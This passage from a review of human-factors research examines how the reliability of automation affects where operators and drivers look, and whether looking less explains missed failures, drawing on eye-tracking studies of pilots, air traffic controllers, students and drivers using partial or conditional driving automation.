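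Experience may help people make these distinctions. According to PsyPost, a study of fighter pilots and drone swarms found that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. This finding concerns the pilots' judgement, not their eye movements, but it suggests that system-wide trust is not inevitable.

Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, had the same 48 people use a version of the MATB in three conditions in turn. The tracking task had fully reliable automation, automation that failed half the time, or no automation. Reliability affected several measures of gaze. However, they also scored participants on how often their eyes switched between tasks, rewarding frequent switching in some conditions and infrequent switching in others. The participants' eye movements were therefore partly a response to the scoring, so the experiment does not cleanly measure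 how people choose to look.

### Experienced and described reliability

Most of these participants had to learn the automation's reliability from experience. Onnasch's students, for example, knew only that the alarm was imperfect. After two blocks, the four groups' average estimates of its reliability were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%. The estimates rose with the alarm's actual reliability, although the two groups with the most reliable alarms underestimated it. People can therefore adjust how much they look without knowing the exact reliability.

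Operators have more trouble learning how reliable automation is when nothing reveals the failures they miss. In the drone simulation Wickens's team used, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded if a pilot had not reported a system failure within 30 seconds. In the MATB, the faulty gauge simply resets after ten seconds. Suppose the automation corrects 42 of 48 malfunctions (87.5%) over half an hour, and the participant notices all the corrections but only two of the six failures. The participant has then seen 42 successes in 44 events and could reasonably conclude that the automation is about 95% reliable. Someone who looks less as a result will see even fewer failures.

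Near-perfect automation gives people few chances to learn that they overrate it. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three video feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one event and raised one false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not. But missing failures does not always make people overrate automation, since the students in Onnasch's experiment underestimated the better alarms even though no one told them about the failures they missed either.

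Experience had its clearest effect on looking when the automation always worked or never worked. In Avril, Cegarra and colleagues' *Automation Type and Reliability Impact on Visual Automation Monitoring and Human Performances* (2022), people worked with the MATB for 90 minutes. Over that time, they looked more and more at an automated task when the automation never worked, and less and less when it always worked. Both changes were much smaller when participants periodically took over the task themselves. Constant success and constant failure are also the easiest patterns to learn, because the outcome is the same every time.

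Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, suggested that operators under high workload may also rely on an earlier judgement of the automation's reliability instead of continuing to check its performance. Their participants had only one task, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, an operator could keep checking a display too rarely after its reliability had fallen.

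A description could give operators information they would otherwise have to look for. In the drone experiment, the pilots heard which errors to expect and then encountered them, so we can't tell how much the description contributed. In a second experiment, reported in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied automation whose reliability depends on the circumstances, and the effect of telling operators when that reliability drops.

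This kind of information could help operators even if they looked no more often overall. Suppose automation is reliable for nine minutes and unreliable for the tenth. An operator who doesn't know this might look every 10 seconds throughout, or 60 times in total. An informed operator could also look 60 times, but every 15 seconds for the first nine minutes and every 2.5 seconds for the last. To detect this difference, a researcher would have to measure gaze separately in the reliable and unreliable periods.

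## Do operators who look less miss more failures?

An operator who looks at a display less often has fewer chances to see each silent failure, so should miss more of them. The size of the increase depends on how long a failure stays visible and whether the operator recognises it when looking. Experiments with air traffic controllers, pilots and students mostly find that people who miss failures look less, but many misses come from people who had looked in the right place.

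### How a longer gap lowers the chance of a look

Suppose a failure stays visible for D seconds and the operator looks at the display exactly every T seconds. If the failure is equally likely to start at any moment between looks, the probability that the operator looks while it is visible is D ÷ T, or 1 if D is at least T.

If the looks come at random moments, T is the average interval between them. The operator averages D ÷ T looks per failure, but sometimes makes several and sometimes none. The chance of none is exp(−D ÷ T), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−D ÷ T).

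For a failure that lasts ten seconds, as in the MATB experiments, the two formulas give these chances:

| Average time between looks | Regular looks | Random looks | Random looks, failure recognised half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 100% | 86% | 63% |
| 10 s | 100% | 63% | 39% |
| 20 s | 50% | 39% | 22% |
| 40 s | 25% | 22% | 12% |

The last column gives the chance of detection if each look reveals the failure only half the time. With random looks, this has the same effect as looking half as often, so each figure in the last column matches the one a row lower in the column before it. If each look reveals the failure with probability p, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−pD ÷ T). If the looks come in bursts with long gaps between them, detection is even less likely.

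How much looking less matters depends on where the operator starts on this curve. An operator who looks at random, on average every four seconds instead of every two, catches 92% of ten-second failures instead of 99%. Going from five seconds to 20 lowers the catch rate from 86% to 39%. If the failure stays visible for a whole minute, an operator who looks every 20 seconds on average has a 95% chance of seeing it. A study can therefore find no link between looking and missing because everyone looked often enough, or because the failures lasted a long time.

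The formula can also be used to estimate how often operators looked from how many failures they detected. If looks were random and every look revealed the failure, the detection rates of 33% and 82% in the 1993 MATB experiment would mean that the constant-reliability group looked at the gauges about every 25 seconds and the variable-reliability group about every six. A fourfold difference should have been visible even in the researchers' informal check of the video, but they saw no consistent difference. Either that check was too crude, or the constant-reliability group recognised fewer of the failures it looked at.

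Three claims are easy to confuse: that people who miss failures look less on average, that looking at the right place shortly before a failure predicts that the operator will detect it, and that making people look more would prevent misses. The third matters most to designers, and neither of the first two is enough to establish it.

### Controllers who missed a conflict

The negative correlation between gaps and detection in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment supports the claim about averages, but it combines groups that used different automation. A study of air traffic controllers is cleaner because it compared each controller's looking with and without automation.

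Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight. Under this proposal, pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft come closer than a set distance. The controllers had a conflict probe, software that flags pairs of aircraft likely to come too close.

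In the first experiment the probe was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and lowered their mental workload. In the second it was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than without it. Only the controllers who missed the conflict had fixated the radar less with the probe than when they worked manually.

Some people move their eyes more than others whatever the task, so a difference between missers and detectors alone could reflect habit. Comparing each controller with themselves helps rule this out, because it shows that the missers changed their behaviour when they got the probe. The participants were also working controllers, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

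However, a significant drop in the missers and no significant drop in the detectors does not establish that the groups differed. The detectors may also have looked less, but by an amount too small or too variable to reach significance. Only a direct test of whether the drop was larger in the missers could show a difference. The radar is also a large area of interest, so a controller could fixate it often without ever looking at the two aircraft on a collision course.

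Sorting people by whether they caught a single failure also makes looking seem less important than it is. Suppose everyone in a group looks at a display at random times, half of them every five seconds on average and the other half every 20 seconds. One failure stays visible for ten seconds, and any look during that time reveals it. By chance, some frequent lookers will miss the failure and some infrequent lookers will catch it. The detectors will have averaged 9.2 looks a minute and the missers 4.6. That is only a twofold difference, although the two halves of the group differ fourfold and looking was the sole cause of detection. A small difference in gaze between detectors and missers is therefore weak evidence that looking hardly matters.

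### The time around a failure

An operator's average looking over a whole session is weak evidence of where they were looking when the automation failed. Mumaw and Billman recommend that researchers also examine fixations tied to an event, such as whether a pilot looked at the autothrottle's mode after it stopped managing airspeed.

At the German Aerospace Center, Bruder and Hasse (2020), in *What the eyes reveal*, recorded the eye movements of 101 people during a simplified task that involved monitoring an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. Participants who detected a failure had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, particularly shortly before the failure and while it lasted. Eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6% of detections. Bruder, Weber and Hasse (2016), in *To look and (not) see*, had earlier reported that gaze differed between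 people who detected failures and those who missed them.

How good 75.6% accuracy is depends on how many failures people detected. If they detected half, always predicting "detected" would be right only 50% of the time, so 75.6% would be much better. If they detected three-quarters, always predicting "detected" would be about as accurate, without any eye-tracking data.

The most useful measure also changes as the failure approaches and passes. Hasse and Bruder compared several time windows in *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection* and found that the number of fixations, their average length, the total time on the area and the time to the first fixation mattered at different stages. This makes sense if looking serves a different purpose at each stage. Before a failure, an operator needs to know what normal looks like and what should happen next. Once the failure has begun,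 the operator has to look at the right area soon enough, and for long enough to confirm it.

Looks made during a failure are poor evidence of what caused the detection, because noticing something odd makes people look at it again. If a participant glances at a gauge, sees that it has shifted and stares at it for two more seconds, the long gaze results from detecting the failure. Only looks made before the failure avoid this problem, and even they may reflect something else about the person, such as interest in the task.

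The same difficulty affects one finding from *Near-Perfect Automation*, the experiment with three video feeds. Foroughi and colleagues report that people who detected the automation's single false alarm had a more complex scan pattern than those who did not, measured from one minute before the false alarm to one minute after it. Someone who has just caught the automation's error after a long run of correct decisions may well start looking for more, so the complex scanning could have followed the detection.

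Participants who detected the failures also looked longer at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it more often. Looking longer at one feed leaves less time for the other two or the rest of the screen, so this result shows that these participants divided their looking differently, but not that they looked more overall.

Only 34% of the 73 participants identified the event that the automation missed, while 67% identified the false alarm. The same people watched the same feeds in both cases. One reason for the gap may be that a false alarm gives the operator something to check, whereas nothing marks an event that the automation missed. In the formula, p may be higher for a false alarm even if operators look just as often.

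Workload can also make looking and detection correlate without one causing the other. In the earlier experiment with three drone displays of differing reliability, Foroughi and colleagues found that people detected fewer automation failures under high workload. A busy operator may check a display less often and also think less about what they see. Researchers who compared only looks and detections would then attribute the whole drop in detection to less frequent looking.

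None of this undermines Bruder and Hasse's main practical proposal, which is to use eye tracking when selecting pilots and controllers, because a selection test only needs to predict who will detect failures. But telling poor monitors to look more often assumes that looking more often is why good monitors detect more failures.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode and left it

An autopilot's mode display shows pilots what the automation is doing, and the mode can change without any action by the crew. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report in which Boeing researchers said that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around each new mode. The figure doesn't show whether those pilots failed to look at the box or looked at it without noticing the change.

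Boeing, NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois designed a simulator study to find out whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation. Mumaw (2000) described the study in a talk, *What's it doing now?*, when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers built in events that careful monitoring should reveal. For instance, they artificially changed a mode on the display three times to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested what each pilot understood about the automation.

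In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more closely than the displays that showed how the automation was set up, and they often failed to notice automatic mode changes.

Mumaw and Billman describe an event that distinguishes looking from understanding particularly well. During cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. To begin its descent at the planned point, the aircraft had to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed vertical path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in VNAV PTH before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine had fixated the unsuitable mode but done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

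More looking would probably have helped few of the 16 pilots who failed. Seven of them had apparently not fixated the mode, and nine had. If the four successful pilots had also fixated it, then four of the 13 who looked corrected the mode. At that rate, about two of the other seven would have corrected it if they had looked, reducing the number of pilots who failed from 16 to about 14.

That estimate is rough because it comes from 20 pilots and one event. Four of the 20 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44% for the true success rate. The event was also unusually demanding. The two modes have similar names, and a pilot had to work out what the displayed one would mean some minutes later, which isn't necessary when a pointer has moved off its mark.

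### Warnings on a screen

A larger set of misses, from a task that required less knowledge, has a different balance. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, trained 26 postgraduate students to recognise eight types of air traffic warning. The students then watched a 50-minute recording of simulated traffic, counted aircraft as they entered, took off and landed, and recorded each warning that appeared in a separate area of the screen. Each of the 189 warnings stayed up for ten seconds. The automation worked, in that it gave the warnings, and the experiment measured whether people saw a brief event on a display away from their main task.

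The students failed to handle 532 warnings. They never fixated 328 of these (62%). They fixated the other 204 (38%) at least once, but did not record 109 of them and recorded 95 wrongly.

By the same calculation, not looking accounts for most of the students' errors but only a small part of the pilots', because students who read a warning nearly always knew what to do. If all 26 students' responses to all 189 warnings counted, there were 4,914 chances to make an error. The students fixated 4,586 of those warnings and handled about 96% of them correctly. If they had also fixated the other 328 and handled them equally well, they would have made about 219 errors instead of 532.

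Both estimates are probably high. They assume that people who did not look would have understood as much as those who did, if they had looked. But the people who did not look may have failed to do so because they were occupied with something else.

Li and colleagues compared warnings that students looked at and entered correctly with warnings they looked at but did not enter. They found no significant difference in the number of fixations on the warning or in the total time spent on it. However, the recording stopped as soon as a student entered a warning and otherwise ran for the full ten seconds, so students had more time to look at the warnings they did not enter. They also tended to reach those warnings later, and some may have run out of time.

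Both kinds of unreported warning, those never fixated and those fixated but not recorded, were more common when one warning immediately followed another. A student still dealing with the first may have looked at the new text without registering that it had changed.

Li and colleagues also trained software to sort the outcomes into four types (never fixated, fixated but not recorded, recorded wrongly and recorded correctly) using eye movements and the timing of the warnings. The best version reached 80% precision, partly because the researchers defined one type as having no fixations and then gave the software the number of fixations. With about equal numbers of each type, a program that identified only that type and guessed among the rest would be right about half the time.

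People doing tasks without automation also fail to report things they have fixated. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, a study of drivers at junctions, recorded 16 cases in which a driver failed to report an approaching motorcycle. In 11 of them, the driver had fixated the motorcycle for at least 60 milliseconds. These drivers made an average of 1.09 fixations on the motorcycles they did not report and 1.36 on those they did. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 11 drivers, only a large difference would have been. The drivers may have noticed the motorcycle and then lost it from short-term memory, which is the possibility the error is named after. Similarly, an operator who reads a gauge correctly, gets interrupted and forgets the reading would leave the same gaze record as one who looked at the gauge without noticing what it showed.

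### Moving the gauges to where people look

The most direct way to test whether looking more prevents misses is to change where people look and measure whether they detect more failures. If people miss failures in the MATB because the gauges are at the edge of the screen, away from the joystick task, moving the gauges closer to it should reduce misses.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the edge to the centre. Twelve people without pilot training monitored them while doing the usual manual tasks. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly, as with the gauges at the edge.

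Participants can still neglect a central display because they also have to look at the tracking target. Duley and colleagues (1997) largely removed the need to choose between the two by laying the gauges directly over the tracking task. When participants looked at the target, the image of the gauges fell close to the fovea, the small central part of the retina used to see fine detail. They still detected fewer malfunctions when the gauges were automated than when they monitored them manually.

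The overlay crowded the screen equally in the manual and automated conditions, so crowding alone, which could make a shifted pointer harder to spot, can't explain the difference between them. The conditions differed in whether the person or the automation was responsible for watching the gauges, and people took in less of what was in front of their eyes when the automation was responsible. In terms of the formula, the experiment made T very short and detection stayed low, so p must have fallen.

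This counts against the idea that missed failures depend only on where people look. It is weaker evidence against making people look more, because having a gauge near the centre of vision is different from deciding to check it, and someone who deliberately turns to a display probably expects to learn something from it. The participants could also have kept their eyes on the target and seen the pointers slightly to one side, where vision is less sharp. If they looked directly at the pointers when they monitored by hand but saw them only peripherally under automation, an accurate enough eye tracker would have found a difference in looking.

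Moving the gauges also does not address failures that people miss in an ordinary layout because they never look towards them. On a screen with widely separated displays, an operator who looks every 40 seconds has at most a one-in-four chance of seeing a ten-second failure, however carefully they look. Looking more often would raise that limit, but how close the operator comes to it depends on whether they recognise the failure. The 747 pilots needed knowledge of the modes to do that, and they could not get it from another look at the display.

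## How much do drivers watch the road when the car steers itself?

Drivers tend to look away from the road more when partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls the speed than when they drive themselves. The average difference is moderate, and several studies found none. Most studies on public roads concern partial automation, not conditional automation (Level 3), which allows drivers to look away.

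Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 37 results comparing partial automation with manual driving from 17 groups of drivers, six on real roads and eleven in simulators. With automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). The results varied more than chance alone would produce, but did not differ reliably between simulators and real roads. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, possibly to check what the automation was doing, but they also looked more at other areas away from the road, by 0.40 standard deviations.

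This average has no equivalent in seconds because it combines shares of time, glance lengths and counts of glances. Vasta and Biondi also counted a wider spread of gaze as looking away, although drivers also spread their gaze when they check neighbouring lanes. The individual studies show more clearly what drivers did.

### Partial automation on real roads

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) lent ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate. They told the drivers to use Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable with, and coded their glances from video. Overall, drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel.

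Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 times that drivers switched Autopilot off themselves during ordinary highway driving. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, used recordings of 19 drivers that ran for up to a year. They compared 148 samples of driving with the automation either active or available but switched off.

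The table combines these researchers' results with Vasta and Biondi's summaries of them.

| Study | Mean glance off the road with automation on | Long glances with automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | Longer, for the touchscreen and instruments | Longest glance increased |
| Morando and colleagues | Longer | 22% of glances down or at the centre stack exceeded 2 s |
| Noble and colleagues | No difference | Longest glance increased |

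Findings on the total time drivers spend looking away from the road are also mixed. It rose in Noble's study. In Gaspar and Carney's, the average did not change, and only the longest spells of looking away grew. These spells could include several glances in close succession, such as two looks at the touchscreen with a brief look at the road between them.

Morando's team found that Autopilot also changed what drivers looked at. Drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest glances away from the road were down towards the lap or to the centre stack, where the touchscreen is. A driver who reads a message instead of checking a mirror may spend the same total time looking away from the road, but knows less about the traffic. Glances at the road were about as long with Autopilot as without it.

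### Why the longest glances matter most

While the automation works, the car stays in its lane however long the driver looks away. Looking away becomes dangerous when something happens that the automation does not handle and the driver looks back too late.

Suppose a driver has two seconds to look back at the road after a hazard appears. A one-second glance away always ends in time, but a 4.8-second glance ends too late if the hazard appears during its first 2.8 seconds. As with the gaps between looks at a gauge, each glance adds exposure only for the time by which it exceeds two seconds.

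Two drivers might each make 100 glances away from the road. The first driver's glances all last one second, while the second makes 95 glances of 0.8 seconds and five of 4.8 seconds. Both look away for 100 seconds in total, with a mean glance of one second. If a hazard must be seen within two seconds of appearing, the first driver always looks back in time. The second looks back too late if the hazard appears in the first 2.8 seconds of a long glance, which adds up to 14 seconds of exposure over the five long glances. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds and nearly 150 metres in 4.8 seconds.

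According to Vasta and Biondi, the 2013 guidelines for in-car devices from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, set separate limits of two seconds for a single glance away from the road and 12 seconds for the total time a task takes the eyes off the road. Some researchers consider these limits too strict, but they offer a common threshold. In Morando's data, 22% of glances at the lap or centre stack exceeded the two-second limit. That figure comes from the time around a driver's decision to take back control. Drivers preparing to do so may watch the road more than usual, so the share may be higher during steady use.

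The longest glance is a less reliable measure than the share of glances above a threshold, because it tends to grow with the number of glances. If glance lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, the longest of ten glances will average 2.9 seconds and the longest of 20 will average 3.6. Noble's drivers made more glances away from the road with automation on. Their longest glances could have increased just because there were more glances, which would also explain why the mean stayed the same.

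Gaspar and Carney's result has a similar weakness if their drivers spent more time with Autopilot than without it, since a longer record is more likely to include an extreme glance. The mean glance at the touchscreen and instruments also became longer, which the number of glances can't explain. But with ten drivers, one or two could have strongly affected that mean.

### Hands-free driving

Newer partial systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but still require them to watch the road. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), nearly 750,000 vehicles have its version, and GM plans to let drivers look away from the road starting in 2028. *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026) gives a total of 1.22 million vehicles for Ford's system.

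In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 14 people a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month each. The participants drove 5,514 miles with Super Cruise engaged. The researchers coded the drivers' gaze frame by frame around each of 187 occasions when the system stopped steering and asked the driver to take over.

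In the five seconds before these requests, 83% of drivers' gaze was on the road, 8% on the instruments and 5% down or on the centre stack. In the last ten seconds before the requests, glances down or at the centre stack lasted 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 0.79 seconds for mirrors and 0.71 for the instruments. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time.

The gap between the 83% and the 74% in Gaspar and Carney's Teslas is not good evidence that hands-free drivers watch the road more. Gershon's team counted any look through the windscreen as a look at the road, and the Cadillac had a camera that tracked the driver's head and triggered warnings when the driver seemed inattentive. The seconds before a takeover request are also not typical, because roadworks or other visible changes ahead can cause the request. The researchers did not compare these drivers with the same people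 driving manually, so their figures do not isolate the effect of hands-free driving.

A report from VDA, the German car industry's association, compares two kinds of partial automation more directly and concludes that drivers looked at the road at least as much with hands-free systems as with hands-on ones. Hands-free driving therefore does not necessarily make drivers watch the road less, at least in cars that monitor where the driver looks. The comparison does not show whether either group watched the road as much as manual drivers do.

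### Weeks of use

Drivers may watch an automated car closely on the first day because it is unfamiliar. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people for a month to see what happens later. Only ten had partial automation, in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. The others drove a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance.

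In a trial run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, researchers recorded when drivers handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. At first, these behaviours were about as common with automation as without it. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to do these things with Pilot Assist as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

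Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, then looked for the same change in two more groups of Volvo drivers. They reanalysed the original ten drivers as group A and added ten in group B and nine in group C. The *Journal of Safety Research* published the study in 2025. The main measure now also included eating, drinking, grooming and reaching for things. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent on any such activity.

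| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B engaged in less side activity with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, and more during the last two. Drivers in group C engaged in about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it from the start, and this changed little. The increase was statistically significant in group B but just missed significance in group A, where side activity also rose during manual driving. Getting used to a borrowed car may explain part of the change in group A.

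The increases are also based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 0.6 hours in the last two weeks. Side activity took up a quarter of that time, or about nine minutes, and each episode lasted 20 seconds on average, so the ten drivers had only about 26 episodes in total.

Group C is less of an exception when measured by hours of use instead of weeks. Its nine drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, so they could have got used to the system before the first period ended. Drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes over the whole month. But group C's training also emphasized the benefits of automation more, and its cars had newer software with more urgent warnings to hold the wheel. The trial cannot separate the effects of these differences.

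Side activity is an imperfect measure of where drivers look. All of group B's increase came from activities like eating and grooming, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of the time with Pilot Assist, while use of electronics fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. A driver can eat while watching the road. In group C, the most common activity was holding a phone, which a driver may do without looking at it. The trial shows that some drivers became more willing to do other things, but not how much longer their eyes were off the road.

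Studies that recorded gaze provide some evidence that where drivers look changes with experience of automation. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle (2019), summarised by Vasta and Biondi, 48 people drove for 40 minutes on each of three days. Drivers using partial automation made longer glances away from the road in the last part of the drive than in the first, while manual drivers did not. In a study on real roads, Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that drivers with experience of partial automation spent more time looking at an added task and a tablet than drivers without that experience.

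Experienced users start looking elsewhere early in a drive. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando's team recorded 16 Tesla owners. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, the proportion of glances down and to the centre stack rose above 18%. Over weeks of use, drivers may change how they behave from the moment they engage the system, and a study of a single drive cannot reveal that change.

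Most of these results also come from cars built between about 2016 and 2018. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that research has mostly covered the earliest partial systems, sometimes with drivers new to the car. Automation that disengages less often could lead drivers to look away more, while better driver monitoring could have the opposite effect.

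### Drivers choose when to switch it on

Drivers can safely look away more often on a quiet, straight highway, and they may also be more likely to switch on the automation there. They could therefore look away more during automated driving than manual driving even if the automation did not cause the difference.

Suppose drivers look away 15% of the time on easy roads and 5% of the time in heavy traffic, whether or not the car is steering itself. They spend equal time driving in each, but use automation for 80% of the driving on easy roads and 20% of the driving in heavy traffic. They will then look away 13% of the time with automation on and 7% with it off, even though automation doesn't affect how much they look away on either kind of road.

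Noble's team reduced this problem by including manual driving only when the automation was available, and Reagan's team by including only highway driving above 25 miles an hour. Neither step removes the problem, because a driver on the same highway can still switch the system off when traffic thickens or rain begins. Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers' glances depended closely on lighting and whether they were following another car, as well as on automation.

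Differences in speed can instead hide some of automation's effect on glances. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) includes eye-tracking data from everyday driving between February 2022 and February 2023. Glances inside the car became shorter as speed rose and longer when the lane-centring system was on. If drivers use automation mostly at high speed, comparing it with manual driving at all speeds would understate its effect. The researchers separated three speed bands, but other traffic and pedestrians could still differ between automated and manual driving.

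In some road studies, researchers decide who uses the automation and when, instead of leaving the choice to drivers. Vasta and Biondi's tables show that the results of these studies conflict. Biondi and Jajo (2024) had 30 people drive for 80 minutes and found that they spent more time looking away from the road and took longer glances at the touchscreen with automation. Mueller and colleagues (2022) compared two groups of ten over an hour and found no difference in glance patterns, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

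Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied 30 drivers over six to eight weeks, sometimes assigning them to drive with or without automation and sometimes letting them choose. When the mode was assigned, drivers handled phones and other objects no more often with automation than without it. But they did so more often in either assigned mode than when they could choose. Assigning the mode keeps drivers' choices from skewing the comparison, but it may itself change how they behave.

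### How widely gaze spreads in simulators

In a simulator, the researcher controls both the traffic and the automation, so easier roads cannot explain a difference between manual and automated driving. Several studies have measured how widely drivers' gaze is scattered instead of how long it stays off the road. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, Louw and Merat (2017) had 60 people with an average age of 36 complete a 40-minute session. Each drove both manually and with partial automation, and their gaze moved more widely from side to side with automation on.

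Damböck and colleagues (2013) found the same in 24 drivers. But Goncalves and colleagues (2020) found no difference among 29 drivers in the horizontal spread of gaze or the percentage of fixations on the road centre. Hatfield and colleagues (2019) also found no difference when they compared separate groups of young drivers for 15 minutes.

A wider spread does not show that a driver is monitoring badly. Looking back and forth between the road and the wing mirrors can produce the same horizontal spread as looking between the road and the scenery. A driver who stares at a phone straight below the windscreen may have a narrow horizontal spread and see nothing of the road. Louw and Merat also measured vertical gaze, which helps to identify that case, but a researcher still has to know what lay in each direction.

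Some of the extra scanning may be useful. In a simulator study by He and colleagues (2022), people supervising partial automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues that helped them anticipate what traffic would do next. Because they didn't have to steer, they had more opportunity to look for these cues. When the same researchers gave drivers a side task, those using automation also spent more time looking at that.

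Simulators may exaggerate how readily drivers take up side tasks, because nobody can be hurt. In Vasta and Biondi's analysis, partial automation increased side activity by 0.76 standard deviations in simulators. The increase on real roads was 0.11 and not statistically significant. The simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers, and Vasta and Biondi found signs that studies with weak or no effects on side activity had gone unpublished. They found no such signs for gaze.

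### When the driver may look away

Conditional automation lets drivers stop monitoring, and some of them do. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) in which drivers who had other tasks to do directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving.

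Cai and colleagues gave their participants no side task and expected them to stay ready for takeover requests. Thirty-four people wearing eye-tracking glasses drove a simulator made from a real Peugeot 308, with a 180-degree screen. The simulated car had Level 3 automation. It passed through country roads, roadworks and a traffic jam, and control switched between the driver and the car several times. A tablet displayed the speed limit, the type of road, upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

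Cai and colleagues found no significant difference between automated and manual driving in the share of time that people looked through the windscreen. This is very different from the drop that Pipkorn's team found, and a likely reason is that Cai's participants had no side task. However, Cai and colleagues counted the road and the landscape on either side as one area, so participants could have looked less at the road and more at the scenery without changing the result.

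Drivers looked at the tablet and the central mirror about 1.6 times as much during automated driving, though from a low starting level. The tablet showed what the car had detected and what was coming, so looking at it was partly a way of monitoring. A study that counted all looks at a screen as distraction would have misclassified these looks.

Cai and colleagues' estimates show that participants looked at the speedometer about three times as much when they drove manually as when the car drove itself, although the researchers write that automation drew more attention to it. A manual driver needs the speedometer to keep to the limit, whereas the automated car adjusted its own speed and the tablet displayed the limit.

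## Do drivers who look away respond later when the automation fails?

Drivers occupied with a screen take longer to respond to a silent failure than drivers watching the road. But in one set of test-track experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they were looking at, and nearly all of those who crashed had expected the car to avoid it. A driver who sees the problem must also realise that the car will not deal with it.

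In an early experiment, De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers on a simulated automated highway where the system missed a car merging in front. Half the drivers did not retake control, and 14% responded too slowly to avoid a collision. The experiment left open whether these drivers were looking elsewhere or watched the other car merge and waited for the system to brake.

### Silent failures in a simulator

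In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are tasks unrelated to driving), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) recorded where 30 people looked before and after silent failures of the automation. Each person supervised a simulated car at 70 mph on a motorway during two drives of about 12 minutes each. The automation failed six times in each drive. Each time, the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, which moved the car very slightly sideways, and a dashboard display stopped showing that the automation was on.

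In both drives, participants read aloud words on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. In one drive they also played a game on a touchscreen in the centre console, finding and touching arrows that pointed upwards. The table shows how their fixations changed when the automation failed.

| Drive | Area | 10 s before the failure | 2 s after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | Road ahead | 75% | 64% |
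| Signs only | Dashboard display | 19% | 33% |
| Signs and game | Road ahead | 34% | 54% |
| Signs and game | Dashboard display | 9% | 25% |

Before the failures, half of the fixations in the drive with the game were on the centre console. After the failures, drivers with the game looked back at the road, while drivers without the game looked at the road less than before because they checked the display. The area counted as the display also included the steering wheel and the driver's lap, so some of those looks may have been at the wheel.

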